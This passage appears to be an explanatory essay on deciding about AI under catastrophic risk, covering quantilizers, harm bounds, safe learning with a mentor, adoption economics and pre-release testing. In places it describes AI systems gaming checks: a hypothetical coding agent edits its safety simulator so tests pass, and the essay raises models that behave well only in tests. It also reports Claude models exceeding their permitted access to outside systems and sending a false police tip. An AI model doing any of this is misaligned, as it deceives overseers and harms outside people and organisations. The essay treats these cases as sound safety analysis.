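*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar idea on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the robot considered more candidate movements, the top-scoring one was more likely to have an overestimated score. The researchers fixed the number of candidates at 75 and spread the choice over several high scorers. The robot then completed about 52% to 53% of tasks safely, compared with 43.8% without selection. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of this gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and rule violations under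 every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

Developers of language models often instead use a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that such a penalty limits how much the behaviour changes but does not ensure that the change is an improvement. A large enough mistaken reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a quantilizer's limit of 1/f holds however high the mistaken estimate is.

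### Weighting the worst outcomes

Some methods of risk-averse planning maximise the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them. The usual measure, conditional value at risk, is the expected utility within the worst fraction of cases. The table applies it to the launch example, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe with a disutility of 5,000:

| Worst fraction counted | Launch, if the model omits the catastrophe | Launch, if the model includes it | Trial, if the model includes its worst surprise |
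|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −590 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | −20.5 | 1.97 |
| 100% (ordinary expected utility) | 8.9 | 3.89 | 1.99 |

If the model includes the catastrophe, Trial is best when the fraction of worst outcomes the agent counts is between about 0.35% and 76%, and Hold is best when it is smaller. If the model omits the catastrophe, an agent that counts the worst 20% chooses Launch. An agent that counts only the worst 1% would choose Trial in both cases, but only because the known failure already makes Launch look bad.

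Estimating the worst fraction of outcomes from simulations is also difficult. Even if the simulator includes the catastrophe and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, there is a 37% chance that it will not occur in any of 1,000 runs.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check that blocks any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The paper compares this check to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. One expert is right, but no one knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide the correct expert's warning. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any expert gives, the true probability can't be higher than that.

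Bengio and colleagues drop the least plausible theories, because using the highest estimate of harm from any conceivable theory would block every action. They keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest prediction among the kept theories never falls below the true probability of harm.

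They tested the check on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which rewards above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The check rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

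The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a guarantee at the 95% level would need an α below about 1 in 20,000. That is close to the end of the range where the check blocked almost everything. A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk. For example, 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of causing an explosion would have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

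Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the weights and the risk that an agent will find loopholes in the harm estimator. The method can catch a harm with an unforeseen cause, but only if someone has specified what counts as harm and one of the theories is correct.

In a more recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would train the system that makes the predictions to estimate the probability that statements are true, without ever rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if giving it was predicted to raise the probability of harm too far above the probability of harm from giving no answer. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with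 and training does not steer towards them.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and its standard of safety is based on what the available evidence supports. If nothing in the data points to a hazard, an honest predictor may miss it too.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when pursuing a fixed objective must end badly, if the objective scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could correct this reward once they saw the problem, but there are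 too many possible problems to exclude in advance.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold v, which lies somewhere between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or its designers' wishes. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The lower baseline is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward, which is much worse because it can rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

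They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the agent's reward function must contain at least

(1/p) × [v × log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what the designers want. Here ε is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The proof has four main conditions:

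- The agent knows how the world works and maximises the reward it was given.
- The designers fix the reward before the agent learns about the world.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- Whether an outcome is attainable reveals nothing about how good it is.

The designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward function has to rank a good outcome highest among whatever turns out to be possible. If it contains too little information to do this, the outcome the agent ranks highest is little better than a random one, and almost all random outcomes are worthless.

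The number of bits required depends on p and ε. If v is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is 1 in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or around 290 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they think that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem therefore predicts catastrophe only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare and no particular one is likely to be attainable.

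The independence condition is also doubtful, because people who dislike one kind of disaster usually dislike similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, but they still assume that the groups' values are independent. In this version, p is the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. If the designers can identify a broad group of acceptable outcomes that the agent can almost always reach, such as those that follow from Hold, p is close to 1 and the multiplier disappears.

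### Why less capability can be better

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with a very limited reward function can do better than an uninformed one if it doesn't optimise too hard. They penalise the agent for moving away from a harmless default policy. The probability of each policy then becomes its default probability multiplied by e^(λ × expected reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where λ measures how hard the agent optimises.

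For example, suppose an agent has a million possible plans and picks one at random by default. Half of them have a written reward of 0 and are really worth 0, and nearly all the rest have a written reward of 1 and are really worth 10. A single plan exploits a loophole, with a written reward of 5 and a true value of −5,000. The expected true value is:

| λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
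| 1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | −17 |
| 5 | −4,995 |

A little optimisation favours the many good plans, but with more, the loophole dominates, even though only one plan in a million uses it. Marklund and colleagues prove that a helpful combination of λ and reward function exists if some of the default policies are really better than others. They don't show how to find it, and in this example raising λ from 1 to 2 turns a gain into a loss.

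### Which methods does the theorem leave open?

Quantilizers fit the theorem well because they limit optimisation directly. Cohen and Hutter's agent also fits it well, despite having unlimited computing power, because it forgoes unprecedented outcomes, including most of the extreme ones a maximiser would find. When every plan looks dangerous, a mentor decides for the agent.

Inverse reward design is more vulnerable to the theorem, which can apply on the grid maps because a route's worst value under the probable goals is a fixed score for that route. A cautious score helps if the agent can still reach a familiar, acceptable outcome. If every attainable outcome is unfamiliar, and familiar outcomes provide no information about the rest, the agent has no basis for choosing.

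Giving extra weight to a plan's worst outcomes doesn't help against a faulty reward function. A plan that reliably exploits a loophole in the function scores well even in its worst cases, so the extra weight can make the system more likely to choose it.

The theorem doesn't cover side-effect penalties and harm checks, because they compare actions with a baseline or a limit on risk. They can still be unsafe, since both depend on the agent or the checker predicting the relevant effects.

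The theorem also does not cover systems whose objective changes while they are in use. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give feedback as they watch the agent act, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Either would reduce how much the designers have to specify in advance, as long as the correction comes before the harm. Many current systems fall outside the theorem too, because developers stop training them before release, after which they no longer explicitly maximise any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems might still behave as if they did.

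## Why are mistakes hard to correct once a system is in use?

Feedback can correct a system in use only if its mistakes are small enough to recover from. The longer the system runs, the more chances it has to make one that can't be undone. Suppose it has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe each time it acts. Its average score looks excellent, but its chance of completing 1,000 actions without a catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per action would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

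Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and see what works. The usual guarantee is that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, which allows many mistakes. An algorithm could make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and still do very well on average. If each mistake carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.99999 per step, but the chance of avoiding it over all million steps would be about 1 in 23,000.

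### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask for advice instead of trying everything itself. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is

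regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent aims for both its total regret and the share of steps at which it asks a mentor for help to fall towards zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers.

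To use a mentor's answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the answer from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good advice about a 3.1 mm spot.

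Safe learning is impossible in general, even when the agent can ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks at a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor could certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, which the agent can't infer from the safe actions in other sections. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent faces a million of them spread over 10,000 sections. If it asks 1,000 questions, it has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections, and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

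### When safe learning is possible

Few real mentors behave as erratically as the one in the proof. Suppose a doctor removes every spot above a certain size, and the agent knows there is a cut-off but not what it is. If the doctor removes a 5 mm spot, the agent learns that it should remove every larger spot too.

Plaut and colleagues use VC dimension to measure how simple the mentor's behaviour is. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of answers is given by some policy the mentor might have. The cut-off rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off would remove a 3 mm spot and leave a 5 mm one. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and in the full proof it grows without limit as T does.

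An agent that knows the set of possible policies can meet both goals if that set has a finite VC dimension and situations don't cluster too tightly. It can also meet them when an adversary chooses the situations, if the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best possible learner.

The algorithm keeps mistakes rare by giving each candidate policy a weight, asking the mentor at random times, and lowering the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks for help when the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. For longer runs it uses a stricter definition of "too far", so the total extra risk falls even though there are more steps.

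Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this agent doesn't need a list of world-models, but it is only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Entering a state with no way out

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to an agent that must also earn reward, where some states are impossible to leave. It gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, after which it cannot switch.

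Some earlier research measures an agent's regret only against what it could still achieve from its present position. By that standard an agent in Hell has no regret, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell has almost the maximum regret. They prove that, under much the same conditions as before, average regret per step and the rate of asking for help both fall to zero.

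If an agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, the rate at which it asks may fall very slowly. The upper limit on this rate is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of situations the agent faces and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe each one. If we ignore constant factors, the limit after a million situations is about 3% if n is 1 and 53% if n is 10. With n at 10, lowering the limit to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ situations. Starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce this number. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

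### The value of waiting

A society deciding whether to adopt a new technology has no earlier adopter to learn from. It can wait and study the technology, or start using it and watch what happens. If it waits, it can still adopt or reject the technology later, whereas an irreversible decision removes that choice. The option value of waiting is the value of keeping that choice.

In the launch example, if U is 5,000 and the probability of the hidden catastrophe is 0.001, Launch is worth 3.89. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The organisation would then launch if it won't happen and hold if it will. This plan is worth 0.999 × 8.9 = 8.89 before accounting for the delay, so waiting is better than launching now if the delay reduces that value by less than 5.

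The value of waiting depends on the harm being irreversible and on what the organisation would learn. If the organisation could withdraw the system after losing only 100, launching now would be worth 8.79, and waiting would be better only if it lost less than 0.1. If the research would catch half of such catastrophes, waiting is worth at most 2.5. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting only delays the benefits.

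### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses (a "disaster"), each sector using it may be unable to switch back. A sector that cannot switch back causes damage forever, in proportion to how advanced the technology is.

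Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. The longer society goes without one, the less likely it seems. A sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × (lifetime loss from being stuck).

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technology. μ is the currently believed probability that there will be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is one, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. If η were zero, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

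In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and η is one half. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that there will be one | Share adopting, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Share adopting, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
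|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. Its potential damage also grows faster, and a few years of delay matter less when the distant future is so valuable.

These long delays depend on the strong assumptions that a stuck sector causes ever more damage and that nobody ever finds a remedy. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, the lifetime loss is 500 times the first year's loss. If people could repair the damage after a decade or two, the best path would be much faster.

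Left to themselves, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy, for example, and still be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster is low enough.

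### What if only use reveals the harm?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed whether everybody uses it or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

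In Gans's two-period model, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Partial adoption scales both down. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in time for the second decision equals the share adopted in the first period.

Suppose b is 1, d is 5, and the planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ of 0.9. Without any learning, AI is worth adopting only if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d, or 20%. If the planner learns by doing and can reverse the decision, it is worth adopting AI fully as long as

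μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is about 32%. (Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model imply a plus.) Between 20% and 32%, the planner expects to lose in the first period but gains enough from the information to make up for it.

The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period. For lab learning, it assumes that research would discover a harm half the time.

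| How the planner learns | Is adoption reversible? | 15% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | 73% | 44% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that if adoption is irreversible, a planner who can learn in the lab should wait, even at a 15% chance of harm. A planner who can learn only by doing should adopt AI in part of the economy, because the planner would learn nothing by waiting and could not act on a warning after full adoption.

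Irreversibility leaves less room for learning by doing than Gans suggests. With these numbers, Gans's formula supports some adoption up to a 27% chance of harm, but the planner would do better never to adopt AI if that chance is above about 23%.

The two papers therefore disagree less about caution than about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed a fixed rate of learning mostly for simplicity, and that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. Gans accepts that laboratories can find many direct harms, as they do for drugs, but doubts they can find harms that depend on how people respond. For instance, a test might show that students use a chatbot to cheat, but not whether they learn more or less after several years of using one.

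For a catastrophe, learning by doing works only if smaller harms come first. In Gans's model, a better second period can make up for a bad first one. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, there may be no second period. A warning is also less likely when the system is used less. At 5% adoption, the planner would have only a 5% chance of discovering a harm.

### Harms that went unnoticed

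Both models assume that people notice a harm soon after it happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is harmful, and that any harm would happen within a year. If monitoring would catch half of harms, a year without a warning should lower the estimate to 11%. If it would catch a tenth, the estimate should fall only to 18%.

Several incidents in 2026 show how long mistakes can go unnoticed. In July the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The company had missed it in its first search, of about 141,000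 transcripts, and found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

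Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour, along with cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact. They support Gans's argument to some extent, because people learned about a problem from small harms, but Anthropic had months to find the cases only because the harms were small.

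These incidents also show that lab learning and learning by doing can overlap. The cybersecurity tests were meant to reveal dangers before they could affect anyone outside, but they led to break-ins at real organisations. Waiting while researchers run such tests is safe only if the tests are properly contained.

### Harms that are noticed but hard to stop

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download a copy and keep using it after the company withdraws the original. A hospital could still stop using its copy, but nobody could make criminals delete theirs, so for misuse, Acemoglu and Lensman's η is close to 1. In their example with 2.6% growth, raising η from one half to 1 lowers optimal adoption after 40 years from 78% to 32%. Publication may also help people discover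 harms, because outside researchers can examine the weights for faults.

People may also come to depend on a system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if they clearly harm learning. They offer this as an illustration and give no evidence of how strong such dependence is. Gans describes a similar problem for developers. By the time a design's harms appear, developers may have gone so far with it that they have no good alternative. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of technology more than safety or efficiency did.

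Once people depend on a system, justifying its withdrawal takes more evidence. If U is 5,000, the launch organisation should prefer Hold to Launch when the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.18%. Suppose it launches anyway, and withdrawing the system later would cause a loss of 100 to the people who rely on it. It should then withdraw the system only if the probability is above about 2.2%, which is twelve times as high.

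### Systems with an off switch

Some systems are much easier to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the central system fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using such measures alongside isolated test environments during research and close monitoring when staff use the models. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

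This is good evidence against treating all AI as irreversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a reliable way to switch back lowers η, which justifies faster adoption. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, and in the Anthropic cases it took months to find the problem or report it. Control Room also covers OpenAI's own research, where nobody outside the company depends on the models and the company controls every copy.

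The value of an off switch to the launch organisation depends on how often people would use it in time. Suppose U is 50,000, the probability of the hidden catastrophe is still 0.001, and stopping the system in time leaves the organisation no worse off than if it had chosen Hold. Without the switch, Launch is worth about −41. With the switch, Launch is better than Trial only if the organisation notices and stops at least 86% of such failures before the damage becomes permanent.

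## What has to be known before a system is released?

If a harm could go unnoticed, or spread too fast for an off switch to help, the organisation has to check for it before releasing the system.

Launch is better than Trial roughly when q × U is below 6.9, where q is the probability of the catastrophe and U is its disutility. The organisation therefore needs upper limits on q and U rather than exact values, and the product of those limits must be below 6.9. It also needs good reasons to trust the arguments behind both limits, and a fallback, here Trial, in case it can't establish them. If the only alternative were Hold, the product could be as high as 8.9, so having a good fallback makes the standard for launching stricter.

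### A limit on the loss

Weitzman held that only strong prior knowledge of the maximum damage could stop the answer from depending on λ, his parameter for the value of civilisation. Under the dismal theorem, a high enough λ outweighs any amount of data. A known maximum rules out greater damage, so nobody has to value it. The knowledge has to be prior because nobody has observed such extremes, so it must come from another source, such as a law of physics or the way engineers have built the system.

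Trial has a limit of this kind, which is why the organisation could value its worst surprise at −5 without knowing λ. If engineers could show that nothing hidden in Launch was worse than −5 either, Launch would beat Trial at any q below 1. With a limit of 500, Launch would beat Trial only if q were below about 1 in 73. With no limit, Launch might be the worse choice even if q were tiny.

A supposed maximum can also be wrong, as it was in the Castle Bravo test.

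### How many trials does it take?

Suppose the organisation runs n independent trials under the same conditions as a real launch, and none ends in catastrophe. If the true probability of catastrophe in each trial is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when n is about 3/q. So after n trials without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

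If U is 5,000, Launch beats Trial only if q is below about 0.00138, which takes about 2,200 clean trials to support. The number rises in proportion to U:

| U | Launch beats Trial if q is below | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Clean trials needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 73 | 220 | 330 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 725 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| 5 million | 1 in 725,000 | 2.2 million | 3.3 million |
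| 80 million | 1 in 11.6 million | 35 million | 53 million |

Each of these trials represents a whole launch, from release to retirement, because q is the probability that launching ever leads to the catastrophe. Testing single actions instead doesn't save any work. If the system will act a million times while in use, the risk per action has to be a million times lower, and the organisation needs about 2.2 billion clean test actions when U is 5,000.

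The 95% describes the test, not the probability that q is low. If q were 0.00138 or higher, at most one in 20 series of 2,200 trials would be clean. Someone who maximises expected utility might require fewer trials. If they initially considered every q from 0 to 1 equally likely, their average estimate after n clean trials would be 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.00138 after 723 trials. If they trusted the organisation's original guess of 0.001, they would launch without any trials. The rule of three is more like maxmin expected utility, since it gives an upper limit on q instead of an average.

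Other industries have standards that testing alone cannot verify. US aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Three billion hours of test flights would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead analyse the design, using data on how often individual parts fail.

### Why clean trials may not count

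The rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that testers can try only the prompts, settings and hazards they think of. After release, users may find applications that nobody tested. A thousand runs of the same ten scenarios also provide much less evidence than one run each of a thousand different scenarios.

Some systems may behave differently in tests than in use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system behaves well only in tests, and that such a system would have a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe in use. It would produce the same clean record as a safe system, so no number of clean trials would lower the 1%. The probability of catastrophe would stay at or above about 0.001, which is low enough to launch if U is 5,000 but more than 700 times too high if U is 5 million.

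The most basic difficulty is that nobody can safely measure the probability of catastrophe through real launches. If each launch had a probability q of 0.00138 of causing the catastrophe, 2,200 launches would have a 95% chance of causing it at least once. Contained trials are safe, but they can't show what would happen without the containment. The organisation can still count warning signs in these trials, such as attempts to do something that would be harmful outside the test. It then needs an argument about how often those signs would lead to catastrophe in real use.

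### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues' formula for the total risk includes P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed. To estimate it, they divide the argument into parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

T means that the background theories are good enough for the purpose, M means that the model built from them is also good enough, and C means that the calculations are correct.

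Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. Errors in calculation are more common. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues still think 1 error per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable estimate.

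Suppose U is 5 million, so q has to be below 1.38 in a million, and the organisation has an argument that q is only 1 in a million. It gives the theories a 99% chance of being good enough, the model 95% and the calculations 99.9%. The whole argument then has a 94% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is

0.94 × 1 in a million + 0.06 × 1 in 1,000 = about 61 in a million,

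which is more than 40 times the limit.

Further arguments would reduce the total risk. If the organisation had three arguments for the same conclusion, each with an independent 6% chance of a flaw, all three would fail only about once in 4,500 cases. The total risk would then be about 1.2 in a million, which is just inside the limit, while two arguments would leave it above the limit.

The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis for black holes has this layered structure. The first argument is that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, those produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments from one team often share assumptions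 and data, so a single error can undermine several of them.

An earlier argument of this kind had a flaw that experts missed for years. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would find their own planet intact even if such collisions destroyed most planets, because nobody would be left on the others to notice. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, but it depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

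Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

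A method that raises a safety report's risk estimate to allow for errors in the report could itself be wrong. Suppose the method would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million, but there is a 90% chance that we should take the reported figure at face value and only a 10% chance that we should use the adjusted one. Weighting the two figures by those chances still gives a risk of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

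Arguments that a system is dangerous need the same scrutiny. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and insist that each step towards it needs separate evidence. Their illustration has six steps: a hazardous use of AI causes real harm, the harm spreads, intervention fails, the result becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, attempts at recovery fail, and the damage is permanent. If each step has a one in three chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 1 in 729, almost exactly the limit when U is 5,000. If each has a one in ten chance, the chance of all six is one in a million. Several routes could lead to the same outcome, so a low probability for one of them doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

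### Estimating losses that have never happened

Without trials to learn from, someone has to make a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against its last launch. Risk managers often have to use rough, disputed expert estimates, and the paper argues that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

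Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to organise such judgements. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. To counter it, an agency would repeat four steps:

1. Writers produce a detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
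2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened.
4. It publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

The expected yearly loss is the sum of each kind of event's yearly rate multiplied by its average loss. If the imagined catastrophes have a total rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and an average loss of 5,000, they add 5 to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't try to imagine them, and accounts for only a fifth of this risk, would underestimate the yearly loss by 4.

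This gap is between the analyst and the underwriters, who may be wrong. The model assumes that their errors about losses cancel on average. If they consistently overestimated the danger, an analyst who ignored the scenarios could be closer to the truth. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which Weitzman questioned. The total excludes catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who do the exercise may become overconfident about such catastrophes.

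Scenario writers work separately from underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a vivid story. A single imagined event with an infinite or enormous loss is not allowed to settle the decision. A worst-case scenario should include how people would respond to it. Some scenarios may have to stay secret, because a misaligned AI that knew them could choose harmful actions that nobody was watching for.

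In August 2026, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, by Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed an exercise for AI modelled on one from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares extreme losses from terrorism with private insurers. For that program, the Treasury describes an attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the modelled losses exceeded $240 billion.

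In the Treasury's exercise, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, so a similar exercise for AI would help estimate U but not q. Asking underwriters for probabilities as well, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, would be a larger change.

Extinction is also far outside insurers' experience. If one unit of utility is $1 billion, a loss of $240 billion gives a U of 240, and about 105 clean trials would support launching. The earlier estimate of U for the death of everyone alive was 80 million, more than 300,000 times as large. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, but reply that damage to a power grid or a hospital costs about the same whatever causes it, and that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year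 to run, so a trial version for AI would be cheap.

### What insurers and economists can add

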